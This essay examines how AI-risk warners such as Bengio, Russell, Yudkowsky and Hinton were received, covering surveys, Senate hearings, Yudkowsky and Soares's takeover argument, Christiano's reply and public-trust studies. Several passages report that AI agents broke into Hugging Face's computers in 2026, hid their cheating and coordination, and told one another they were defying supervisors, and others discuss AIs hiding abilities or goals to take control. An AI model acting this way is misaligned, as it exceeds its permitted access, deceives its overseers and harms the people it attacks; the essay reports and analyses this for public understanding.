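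Bengio oversees assessments of how dangerous AI agents are and how well existing safeguards work, while also running LawZero, an organisation whose purpose assumes that agents are dangerous and that the world needs a better safeguard. Because LawZero is a non-profit, he has no shares in it that could rise in value, but he does have donors, staff and a scientific idea to defend. The 2026 edition lists LawZero beside his name, and the UN's *Panel Members* introduces him as its co-president. These disclosures do not show who had the final word on passages about the kind of system he is building. The usual remedy is for a chair to step aside from such passages, and Tucker and colleagues proposed rules of this kind for the UN panel.

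Some observers think Bengio focuses on the wrong risks. Alex Reisner of The Atlantic heard him at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025. According to Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, Reisner noted that Bengio worried AI might one day help politicians manipulate opinion but did not mention the fake videos that were already doing so. Bengio put the catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away. The criticism is fair for that conversation but less so for his work as a whole, since his team's 2026 report covers scams, faked intimate images and manipulation at length.

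### Russell before and after ChatGPT

Russell's standing before 2023 is easier to interpret than Bengio's afterward, because there was little public concern about AI catastrophe to raise it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he developed his proposal for machines that are uncertain what people want and learn it from what people do. Two years later, a year before ChatGPT came out, the BBC invited him to give the Reith Lectures, its most prestigious series of radio talks. Two of the four lectures were on weapons and jobs rather than the control of superintelligence, but no news event at the time required the BBC to choose a guest on AI.

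Researchers were less welcoming. Melanie Mitchell replied to the book in the New York Times in 2019. Russell had used the climate example too, and Mitchell doubted that a machine could be intelligent enough to get rid of humanity yet fail to understand what people had meant by the request. Russell answers this kind of objection by saying that a machine can understand a wish without caring about it. Events have partly supported both of them. Language models turned out to be good at working out what people mean, as Mitchell would expect. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 probably understood that OpenAI did not want them to, which supports Russell's point.

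People often told Russell that human-level AI was too far off to worry about. In *Human Compatible* he asked them to suppose that astronomers had found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to look for a way to deflect it, because nobody could say in advance how long that would take. Urgency depends on both the time available and the time needed, and critics who argue only that AGI is distant don't address how long a solution would take.

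The asteroid comparison is generous to Russell in one respect, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and engineers know what it is made of, whereas in 2019 nobody knew what an advanced AI would look like. People who prepare too early may prepare for the wrong thing, and this happened to some extent with Russell's own proposal. He had in mind a machine that pursues an objective its designers wrote down, but the industry then built systems that learn mostly by imitating human text. Companies did adopt something like his idea of learning from what people do, since they train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. But they usually treat what is learned from those ratings as correct when they optimise the chatbot, which discards the uncertainty that, in Russell's proposal, was supposed to make the machine accept being switched off.

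Russell's case does not depend on predicting when dangerous AI will arrive, so he had less to lose than most warners when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. For the same reason, he had no striking new message when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, apart from the call for a pause. That month the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Russell were the first two names on it. The letter is hard to reconcile with an argument that does not depend on dates, since a six-month pause made sense only if the next models might be dangerous. Russell thought they might be, saying that GPT-4 was limited in its ability to carry out complex plans but that later versions might not be.

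The companies did not pause. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a course paper by two MIT students that was not peer-reviewed, examines what signatories meant by signing. The students emailed 143 early signatories, received contributions from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a well-known computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". If the 37 were typical, newspapers that counted the signatories as followers of Russell and Bengio were wrong about many of them.

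There is no proper count of articles, but the paper also gives some idea of how the two men's press profile compared with Hinton's. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the public had heard the opinions of only a few signatories, such as Elon Musk and Tegmark. Five weeks after Bengio and Russell put their names at the top of the most widely discussed warning about AI up to then, Hinton resigned from Google and could hardly keep up with requests to talk. His resignation gave reporters much more of a story than two signatures among thousands.

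Russell has since worked mostly through institutions. He advised on both editions of the International AI Safety Report and became president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before the governments' summit there. He and Bengio have also convened meetings with leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, to agree on dangers that no country should allow. These roles show that other scientists want to work with him, but none gives him an official mandate like Bengio's.

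### Russell's argument in the surveys

In its surveys, AI Impacts asked researchers whether Russell's argument pointed at an important problem. It quoted a passage in which he says that the danger lies in a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not in "spooky emergent consciousness", and then gives the reasoning behind the coffee robot in general terms.

In 2016 about 39 percent of surveyed researchers called the problem Russell describes very important or one of the most important in the field. About 58 percent did in the summer of 2022, and about 54 percent in the autumn of 2023. Support for his argument rose by 19 points before ChatGPT and then stayed roughly level, whereas the same surveys' forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive hardly changed until ChatGPT and then moved much earlier.

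This is good evidence for his claim that the argument does not depend on AGI being near. Researchers came to take the argument more seriously while they did not think AGI was getting much closer, and their view of it did not rise further when they suddenly began to think AGI was. It also counts against the idea that his colleagues took the argument more seriously because of ChatGPT.

The change between the first two surveys is weaker evidence that Russell persuaded anyone. *Human Compatible* came out between them, but so did GPT-3, and many younger people who had grown up with the subject joined the field. The small fall in 2023 may not be meaningful, because AI Impacts contacted authors from more conferences that year. As with its other questions, most of the people it contacted never answered.

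The result is compatible with Field's finding that most experts do not know the term instrumental convergence, because AI Impacts explained the argument before asking about it. People who have never looked for Russell's argument may still find it reasonable once they read a paragraph explaining it.

Respondents could also call the problem important without considering it a priority. In 2016 nearly two thirds of them thought it less valuable to work on this problem than on others in AI, and in 2022 about two fifths still did. Because the surveys introduced the argument as Russell's, respondents who had used his textbook as students may have been reacting partly to his name. To separate trust in Russell from agreement with him, AI Impacts would have had to show some respondents the same passage without his name.

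### The Senate hearing of July 2023

Bengio and Russell testified together on 25 July 2023 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. The third witness was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which was building the technology. Bengio had only recently become concerned about AI's risks, while Russell had warned about them for years. All three told the senators that the risks were serious.

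Bengio told them that he and other leading researchers had sharply shortened their estimates of how long human-level AI might take to arrive. He said governments could influence four things: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems' goals match human intentions, how capable they are, and how much they can affect the world. He wanted faster regulation, more research on safety, and research on defences in case someone built a rogue AI anyway. He thought secure laboratories under international oversight should develop these defences, because a company or government with sole control of the defences might abuse them.

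Russell's requests were easier to turn into law. He asked for a regulatory agency, an absolute right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. He also wanted systems that broke the rules to be taken off the market, and a kill switch that someone must activate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan for an American AI law. It included licensing by an independent oversight body and a right to know when one is dealing with an AI, both of which fit Russell's testimony. The senators did not adopt Bengio's proposal for laboratories or Russell's for a kill switch. They did want "safety brakes" for high-risk uses, meaning notice to the people affected and review by a human. Neither witness deserves much of the credit for the plan, because Sam Altman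 had asked the same subcommittee for licensing in May and the senators were already interested. Congress never passed the plan.

Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, the kind of event Russell had named as the trigger for his kill switch. OpenAI chose to contain the agents, though no federal law required it to. Russell had identified the right event to prepare for while publicly available systems could do little more than talk. He had not predicted when it would happen, so this was not a successful forecast in the usual sense.

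Britain chose Bengio as chair a little over three months after the hearing. Both men were senior academics with no AI company to protect, and Russell had worked on AI risk for much longer. But Russell had spent years telling colleagues that the foundations of their field were mistaken. Bengio had doubted the risk himself until that spring, which may have made it easier for other doubters to accept him as a neutral chair.

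## How have the press, politicians and researchers received Eliezer Yudkowsky?

Yudkowsky tells AI researchers that they will kill everyone if they succeed, which is harsher than Russell's view that they have defined their task wrongly and could define it better. He has never had an official role like Bengio's. Yet by the end of 2026 several members of Congress were demanding the ban on superintelligence that he had campaigned for, though they mostly cited other people.

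### From building AI to trying to stop it

Yudkowsky originally wanted to create a superintelligence. Kevin Roose profiled him in the New York Times on 12 September 2025, and LET, a research group at Mexico's national university, summarized the profile in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*. According to the summary, Yudkowsky still hoped in 2005 to make a "friendly" AI that would serve human welfare, but the more he learned, the less possible he thought this was. He concluded that a machine could be extremely intelligent without being friendly, and that almost any goal could lead it to harm people. He also feared that AI would improve itself too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake.

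He argued for these views mainly on LessWrong, an online forum he founded. In 2022 he posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long list of reasons to expect disaster. According to LET, he also began to speak of "death with dignity" because he thought humanity would lose if it relied on giving AI human values.

Yudkowsky reached his largest audience up to then on 29 March 2023, when TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023). The open letter that Bengio and Russell had signed came out the same day. Yudkowsky respected the signatories but had not joined them, because he thought the letter was "asking for too little". He wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters that train AI, worldwide and indefinitely. He wrote that countries should be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that broke the ban, and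 that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

TIME introduced him as "widely regarded as a founder of the field" of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems want what people want. Futurism and Business Insider reported on his article, and it came up at a White House press briefing. Hinton was still at Google, so this attention was not due to him. Some of it was due to GPT-4, which had come out two weeks earlier, and to the letter, since Business Insider presented his article as a reply to it. But TIME could have asked many other people to comment on the letter.

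MIRI's priorities changed along with Yudkowsky's. Since 2024 it has worked mainly to tell politicians and the public about the danger and the need for a worldwide halt, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026). By March 2026 its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13.

### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They begin with how companies make AI. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of connection strengths set by training, not from instructions that engineers write line by line. Engineers can look at every connection strength but usually can't tell from them why the model gave a particular answer. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe modern AI as grown rather than designed.

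They argue that training therefore doesn't settle what an AI wants. Training rewards good behaviour, but many different motives can produce that behaviour while training lasts. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a liking for sex and sweet food because these helped their ancestors reproduce. People later invented contraceptives and artificial sweeteners, and learning that evolution had favoured leaving many descendants did not make them care about doing so. In the same way, a system trained to be helpful might end up wanting something that merely accompanied helpfulness in training. It could then kill people without hating them if it had a use for the energy and materials they depend on.

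Yudkowsky and Soares next claim that a superintelligence would win any conflict with humanity. BB, a Russian-language news site in Latvia that printed an extract from the book in June 2026, describes their analogy of an ice cube in water. They say they can't predict how a superintelligence would kill people, only that it would, just as nobody can predict the path of each molecule but everybody knows the ice will melt. The analogy shows how someone can be sure of an outcome without knowing the details, but it gives no reason to be sure of this one, because people know from experience that ice melts and have no experience of superintelligence. Chess is a closer comparison, because a beginner can safely predict that they will lose to a strong program without knowing its moves. But chess players start with equal pieces, whereas in a conflict with a new AI, humans would start with an advantage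 because they would control the power stations.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that nobody would get a second try. Engineers usually make things safe by studying what went wrong, as they did with aircraft. Researchers can experiment on AI systems too weak to take over, but their method has to work the first time on a system that is strong enough. They conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence, because neither a careful company nor a dictator could control it.

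They want an international treaty to enforce this. Researchers at MIRI compared four ways governments might handle AI, found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except a worldwide halt, and drafted a sample treaty. They have also studied how countries could check on one another by tracking where AI chips are, making sure nobody uses them for large training runs, and testing what AI models can do.

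To accept the book's title, a reader must be nearly certain of every step in the argument. Suppose a reader thinks each of four claims is 90 percent likely, given the ones before it: that engineers can't check an AI's motives, that training leaves it with motives that conflict with human survival, that it would win the conflict, and that people would have no chance to correct it. The chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 41 percent. Yudkowsky could answer that even if the first superintelligence were harmless, other companies would build more, and one of those might be dangerous. That is a good reply, but it holds only if a harmless superintelligence would not help people prevent the dangerous ones.

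### The press and the book

The book reached eighth and then seventh place on the New York Times bestseller list, according to MIRI (2026), which said the book might not have made the list without MIRI's supporters. An organised campaign makes the sales a weaker sign of public interest. The New Yorker, the Guardian and Audible later put the book among the best of 2025. Those choices did not depend on how many copies MIRI's supporters had bought, though an editor can admire a book without agreeing with it.

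Three articles from different countries agree that readers should take the danger from AI seriously. According to LET, Roose thought it would be wrong to ignore Yudkowsky's ideas because AI companies still don't know how their language models work. Datta (2026), reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for India's Business Standard, praised the opening chapters on how companies make AI for bringing "great clarity to the discussion". BB said AI safety had never been more urgent.

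Yudkowsky's certainty did not persuade everyone. BB found Yudkowsky and Soares's book clear enough for a ten-year-old but complained that they cut corners and reasoned from faulty syllogisms. Roose thought an attack like the one in the Terminator films was unlikely.

Roose doubted that treaties could stop AI, particularly with President Trump so close to the industry. He expected people to keep finding AI more useful than dangerous unless there was an obvious catastrophe. This was a political forecast, not an opinion on whether the proposed ban would be right, and someone who agrees with the book could make the same one. BB called the proposal radical without saying whether it was wrong.

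None of these three is a hostile review, so they can't represent everything journalists wrote about the book. They match the Bloomberg article of September 2026, which treated the book as extreme but the risk as real. Journalists could evidently reject Yudkowsky's confidence and still accept much of his case.

Soares has become at least as visible as Yudkowsky. Most of the media highlights MIRI listed for spring 2026 were his. He gave two long interviews to British outlets and a talk at Harvard, and appeared in a public debate chaired by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who ended it by supporting a treaty to ban superintelligence. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes Soares speaking outside Anthropic's office in March at the largest AI safety protest in American history. The protest drew 200 people, compared with about 25 at earlier ones.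 That month, Yudkowsky was one of many people in AI who appeared in *The AI Doc*, a documentary that sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days.

### Paul Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, a researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's fear, wrote the most detailed reply to his 2022 list. Christiano invented the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers and later ran safety work at the American government's AI Safety Institute. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists 19 points of agreement and more than 20 of disagreement.

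Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there is a good chance powerful AI will deliberately and permanently take control from people, perhaps in a sudden coup. He thinks there may never be a clear warning that persuades everyone, and he did not know of any plan for aligning AI that was likely to work without major revision. AI researchers who find these claims absurd therefore can't cite him against Yudkowsky on these points.

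Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most about how much people can learn before the first critical try. Christiano accepts that alignment has to work on that try, but he says Yudkowsky often treats this as if earlier experiments could teach nothing. He argues that researchers can build small models of the failures they fear and study in advance how an AI might learn to deceive its programmers. In his view, the real difficulty is that companies can make useful products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time.

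Yudkowsky and Soares answer in the book that a lesson learned from systems too weak to kill anyone may not hold for systems that can. That depends largely on how quickly AI improves. What worked on one system will probably work on the next if the next is only slightly more capable, but it may not after a sudden jump. Christiano expects small steps because he thinks AI will speed up research gradually, much as more researchers would. He also expects it to help with safety research. Yudkowsky expects sharp gains. Their disagreement about experiments is therefore partly about the speed of progress, which is easier to observe.

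Yudkowsky has also described an AI that hides its abilities until it is strong enough to win. Christiano replied that companies train their systems to do impressive things, so training would eliminate any system that held back. He added that before an AI could build microscopic machines, people would have seen other AIs do something nearly as remarkable. This makes it less likely that an AI's abilities would surprise everyone. It does less to rule out betrayal, because an AI could show all its abilities and still hide its goals.

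Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for AI training than evolution, because people choose which animals to breed and can also deliberately shape what an AI learns. He expects that breeding humans for friendliness and obedience would have produced friendly and obedient humans, at least within the present range of human behaviour. He guesses that the process would break down only far beyond human ability. This is somewhat reassuring about the next few generations of AI, but Yudkowsky's warning is about systems far beyond human ability.

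Christiano called some of Yudkowsky's reasoning "sloppy" and several of his claims "wildly overconfident", and he listed past predictions that he thought had gone wrong. Yudkowsky's pessimism owes much to his own failed attempts to solve the problem. Christiano did not find those failures very informative, since few people had ever worked on the problem and MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely. The objection is strong, because someone who fails to solve a problem learns that it is hard for him, but learns much less about how hard it would be for thousands of others.

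Even so, someone who trusts Christiano completely and Yudkowsky not at all should be very worried. If Anyone Builds It quotes Christiano's 2023 estimate of a 20 percent chance that most people would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future by then at 46 percent. By November 2026 he was warning his audience in Toronto of a takeover within three years.

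In late 2025, critics of the book could say that nobody had yet seen an AI improve itself continually or plan strategically against people. The attack on Hugging Face the following July weakened the objection about strategic planning. The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Yudkowsky could correctly point out that training had produced systems that understood what people wanted and did something else, and Christiano that people had caught weaker systems misbehaving and could now study how it happened. The attack does not settle whether the lessons will carry over to much stronger systems.

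Governance researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had six papers at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and the subject was how to govern AI, so the papers are weak evidence of what researchers think of the book's technical argument.

### Hinton's disagreement

Hinton does not believe people who say that everyone will die, because "We don't know that." Like Christiano, he objects to the certainty. But Hinton exaggerated Yudkowsky's certainty when he put it at 99.999 percent, which the book's website calls "an insane degree of confidence".

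It is hard to compare their views because they answer different questions. Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. Hinton usually gives the chance of disaster overall, which also depends on whether anyone builds one:

chance of disaster = chance that someone builds it × chance of disaster if they do

Suppose Yudkowsky thought there was a 60 percent chance that someone would build a machine more intelligent than people, and a 95 percent chance of disaster if they did. His overall figure would be 57 percent, and Hinton's private estimate of "more than 50%" could be just as high. But Hinton thinks such machines are probably coming fairly soon. If he put the chance of someone building one at 90 percent and the overall risk at 55 percent, his chance of disaster if one were built would be 61 percent. On these illustrative numbers,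 they disagree by about 34 points about how dangerous such a machine would be, and the gap is much wider if Hinton's public figure of 10 to 20 percent is the right one to use.

This ambiguity is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares dislike a single probability of doom. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that people who hear a high number may give up because they assume nobody can prevent the disaster.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. If so, they don't need the certainty that Hinton and Christiano reject, since even Hinton's lowest figure is twice that. A sceptic could accept the 5 percent and still oppose a ban, if he thought it would fail or that enforcing it would be nearly as dangerous as AI. Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war makes the worry about enforcement reasonable.

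Hinton is closer to Yudkowsky on what to do. He signed a Future of Life Institute petition to halt the development of superintelligence, CBS News reports in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

### Meetings, endorsements and laws

Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, gave the book its clearest political endorsement. He held up a copy at a congressional hearing in January 2026. In late February he announced that he was pushing for legislation to keep AI controllable, and his announcement referred to the book, according to MIRI. That reference is good evidence that the book directly influenced him.

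By 19 March, Yudkowsky and Soares had briefed Bernie Sanders on superintelligence alongside other researchers, including Kokotajlo and Jeffrey Ladish, and Sanders had released a nine-minute video of the meeting. MIRI said that a two-minute excerpt "went viral on Twitter". A LessWrong commenter, yams, also thought at first that the excerpt was taking off, but later added that it had started at about 200,000 views an hour, then dropped steeply, and hadn't really reached people outside the usual circles.

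On 25 March Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law. Sanders gave jobs, privacy and democracy as reasons alongside human survival, so the bill can't be attributed to the briefing alone. The journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of extinction alienated some people on the labour left, who think that technology companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving.

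Sanders then proposed much of what Yudkowsky wanted. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek agreements with other countries. Violators of the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill is milder than MIRI's proposal because its pause on other advanced AI could end once safety rules were in place. It also relies on diplomacy and export controls and does not threaten airstrikes.

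The announcement mentions neither Yudkowsky nor his book. Sanders and Casar based their case on that summer's break-ins and on the companies' past promises to stop if their technology became unsafe. Sanders had done the same in August, when he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that they were "losing control" of what they were building (Sanders, 2026).

| 2026 | What Sanders did | People or evidence he relied on |
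|---|---|---|
| By 19 March | Released a video of a briefing | Yudkowsky, Soares, Kokotajlo, Ladish |
| 29 April | Held a public panel on extinction risk | Tegmark, David Krueger, two scientists in China |
| 10 August | Wrote to three AI companies | Break-ins and other incidents |
| 3 September | Announced the bill to ban superintelligence | Break-ins and the companies' own promises |
| 16 September | Held a private Senate briefing | Hinton, Tegmark, Cotra |
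| 2 December | Gave a speech in the Senate | Hinton, Bengio, Hubinger |

At the April panel, all four speakers agreed that warnings such as Hinton's were not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). In December Sanders told the Senate, "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts." Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he then quoted a Nobel laureate, a leading computer scientist and a senior employee of Anthropic. He was trying to win over other senators and evidently expected other names to impress them more than Yudkowsky's, though he may have trusted Yudkowsky as much as he did in March.

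Congress had not adopted any of this by December. Sanders planned to reintroduce his bill in January 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The nearest thing to a halt came shortly before the speech, when Amodei announced that Anthropic was stopping development of its most advanced models for fear that people could lose control of them. Unlike a treaty, that decision does not bind Anthropic's competitors, and the company can reverse it.

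### His own standing, or concern about AI?

Some of Yudkowsky's success came before the alarm of 2026, so that alarm can't explain it. His book came out weeks after GPT-5 had disappointed people, when White House officials were declaring that the doomers had been wrong. The bestseller list, the end-of-year lists, Sherman's endorsement and the meeting with Sanders all came before the break-ins of July 2026. More than half of Americans polled in October 2025 feared that AI would destroy humanity, so there was an audience for such a book whoever wrote it. But in these cases editors and politicians chose him and Soares when they could have chosen other warners.

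Concern about AI risk then grew much faster than Yudkowsky's own standing. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 members of the next Senate and 120 of the next House who had made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously. The count is rough because the AI model Claude graded the statements first and Amram checked the senators more carefully than the representatives. In a Politico poll cited in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

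Politicians who joined in that autumn usually explained why without referring to Yudkowsky. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) traced the alarm in September to people inside Anthropic. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence because so many of the companies' own engineers and scientists were warning of disaster, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. MIRI gives a similar account. It says it has warned of extinction for over two decades, that policymakers learned of the danger "only recently", and that the new debate followed Coxon's resignation, the break-ins and the calls for a slowdown from inside the industry.

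Yudkowsky may still have influenced the people politicians were listening to. Roose's profile credits him with great influence on technology industry leaders, and some of the researchers who gave warnings in 2026 had known his arguments for years. Hubinger, whom Sanders quoted in the Senate, had worked at MIRI before joining Anthropic.

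## How much do credentials and independence explain?

Sanders relied on Hinton and Bengio's scientific reputations when he quoted them to the Senate instead of Yudkowsky. Yann LeCun has much the same reputation and thinks they are wrong.

### One award, opposite conclusions

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for the same line of research, so a listener who knows only about the award can't use it to choose between them. Two of the three are worried, but that majority is weak evidence. Suppose the listener starts undecided and thinks each laureate has a 60 percent chance of being right on such a question, independently of the others. LeCun's view then cancels out one of the other two, and the listener ends up 60 percent confident that the worried side is right, the same as if he had heard only Hinton. Even 60 percent is too high, because Hinton and Bengio are friends who changed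 their minds in the same months after seeing the same language models.

The award still helped the warners. Before 2023 a sceptic could say that hardly anyone who built modern AI was afraid of it. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay, describes this as one of the main criticisms that people working on AI safety used to face. It also mentions a friend of the writer who had resisted arguments about AI risk until he heard Hinton in May 2023. One eminent expert's concern is enough to disprove the claim that no serious expert is worried, even if LeCun disagrees. The credential led people to consider the argument, but it gave them no reason to prefer Hinton's conclusion to LeCun's.

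LeCun may simply have kept a dismissive view of AI takeover that all three men once held. Bengio was just as dismissive in 2018, and he worked for a university, so LeCun's long employment at Facebook, which had an interest in light regulation, may not explain his view.

### Does building AI make someone an authority on its dangers?

Critics of the pioneers' authority argue that knowing how a network learns is different from knowing what companies, armies and criminals will do with it. Similarly, an engineer who understood the first car engines perfectly could not have worked out from them how many people would die on the roads. Bengio's own case for worry depends heavily on what those groups do with AI.

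*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* also raises doubts about the three men's technical expertise. It argues that they know less about the newest models than the researchers who build them, and credits them with only one big paper between them in the previous five years. Like nearly everyone else, they also failed to foresee how fast AI would improve.

The essay credits the pioneers with one excellent prediction. They kept working on neural networks through a lean period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, when most researchers preferred symbolic AI, which relies on explicit rules. But the author suspects that they were right for the wrong reason. They liked neural networks because brains are made of neurons, whereas the networks probably succeed for mathematical reasons that have little to do with biology. A commenter replied that the pioneers had copied the brain because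 it is so capable, and had ended up with capable machines. That is a fair answer, since people who look in the right place deserve some credit even if their theory is incomplete. But it is still only one success, and predicting which method would work is different from predicting how it would affect the world.

The best argument for trusting the pioneers is that few others understand the subject better. The researchers who train the newest models mostly work for the companies that sell them. Safety researchers know the arguments well, but many entered the field because they already found them convincing. Physicists could calculate the power of an atomic bomb before anyone had built one, but the essay points out that nobody has a comparable theory of AI. It concludes that people should give the pioneers more weight than most other sources, but give any single expert less weight on this question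 than on most others. By that standard the friend changed his mind too much, though he treated the pioneers as people sensibly treat experts in better understood subjects.

This seems right, except that the author also proposes to discount Judea Pearl, who worries about AI risk, and Melanie Mitchell, who does not, because the methods they worked on have achieved less than deep learning. That again treats success at building systems as a measure of judgement about their dangers.

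A pioneer's knowledge is also more useful for some parts of the argument than for others. Hinton is well placed to say that copies of a model can share what they learn, but he has no special knowledge of whether governments would notice a dangerous system in time. An audience that treats him as an expert on the whole argument will trust him too much on the second point.

### How the public rates AI scientists

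Most people who hear these warnings don't consider the pioneers' publication records. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (2018) notes that Americans generally think well of scientists but can't name a living one. Reporters therefore have to state Hinton's credentials each time they introduce him, and his profession's general reputation may matter as much as his prizes.

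That reputation is mixed. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) draws on national surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In February 2025, 1,716 American adults rated AI scientists and scientists in general on 13 qualities, from 1 to 5. In November 2023, 1,538 adults had answered questions about climate scientists. Higher scores are more favourable, so a low score for unintended consequences means people think the scientists cause them.

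| Quality | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

Respondents rated AI scientists only about a quarter of a point below other scientists on competence, but 0.59 points below them on trustworthiness. If credibility depends on both knowledge and honesty, AI scientists lack it mostly because people doubt their honesty, and more prizes would do little to change that.

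AI scientists' lowest score was for unintended consequences, which may help the warners, because a scientist who says his field is creating something it can't control is agreeing with what the public already suspects. But the survey didn't separate professors from company employees, so we can't tell from it whether Americans trust Bengio or Russell more than someone at OpenAI. It was also conducted before the break-ins of 2026.

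Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024) reported that 88 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans had confidence in October 2024 that scientists would act in the public interest. Americans were much less divided over AI scientists. In Walter and colleagues' 2025 data, liberals rated scientists in general 0.85 points higher than conservatives did, but AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. The difference for climate scientists had been 1.32 points. Political ideology explained 2 percent of the variation in ratings of AI scientists and 31 percent for climate scientists. A scientist who warned about AI in early 2025 therefore had less reason than a climate scientist to expect conservatives to dismiss him because of his profession.

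Ordinary people also tend to be more worried about AI than experts are. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 of 71 short descriptions of things AI might do, which ranged from creating jobs to regarding humans as a threat. The experts thought these developments more likely than the public did, but saw lower risks and greater benefits, and gave risk less weight in their overall judgement. The expert sample is small, and the comparison averages over many uses of AI unrelated to catastrophe. Still, it suggests that Hinton and Bengio are closer to the public's view than to the typical expert's.

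Surveys of researchers may undercount those who are unconcerned. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined to take the AI Impacts survey because many of its questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

### Experiments that vary the messenger

No published experiment appears to have given people the same warning about AI under different names, with Hinton's or Bengio's among them.

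*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a test of AI risk arguments that came fairly close to measuring the effect of credentials. One argument, simply that experts are worried, lowered people's estimates of the danger. A commenter on the post gave a convincing explanation. The argument implied that experts put the risk at about 5 percent, and most people had started higher. The commenter wanted the test repeated with named people who hold stronger views, such as Hinton, Bengio and Musk, and with LeCun for comparison. Until someone does that, the best guess is that citing experts in general reassures people about AI, while citing Hinton by name might alarm them.

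The closest experiment on a change of mind is Lyons, Hasell and colleagues' *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, which studied Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and then came to support them. The study examined why converts persuade. One possibility is that people trust a convert more because admitting an error is hard. The other is that his arguments seem stronger because he has visibly weighed both sides.

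In spring 2017, Lyons and colleagues showed 727 American adults one of three videos cut from the same speech. In the first, Lynas only argued for genetically modified crops. In the second, he also contrasted his old beliefs with his new ones, and in the third he added an explanation of how he had changed his mind. People who saw either of the conversion videos rated his arguments about 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale than people who saw the first. They rated his credibility only 0.02 points higher after the second video and 0.13 points higher after the third, and neither difference was statistically significant. Explaining how he had changed his mind did not make his arguments seem any stronger. Lyons and colleagues concluded that converts persuade through their arguments, not because admitting a past mistake makes them seem honest.

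If the same is true of Hinton, his change of mind made people take seriously an argument that Russell had been making for years, rather than making them think Hinton was more honest. That would fit his reception fairly well, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the paper's title suggests.

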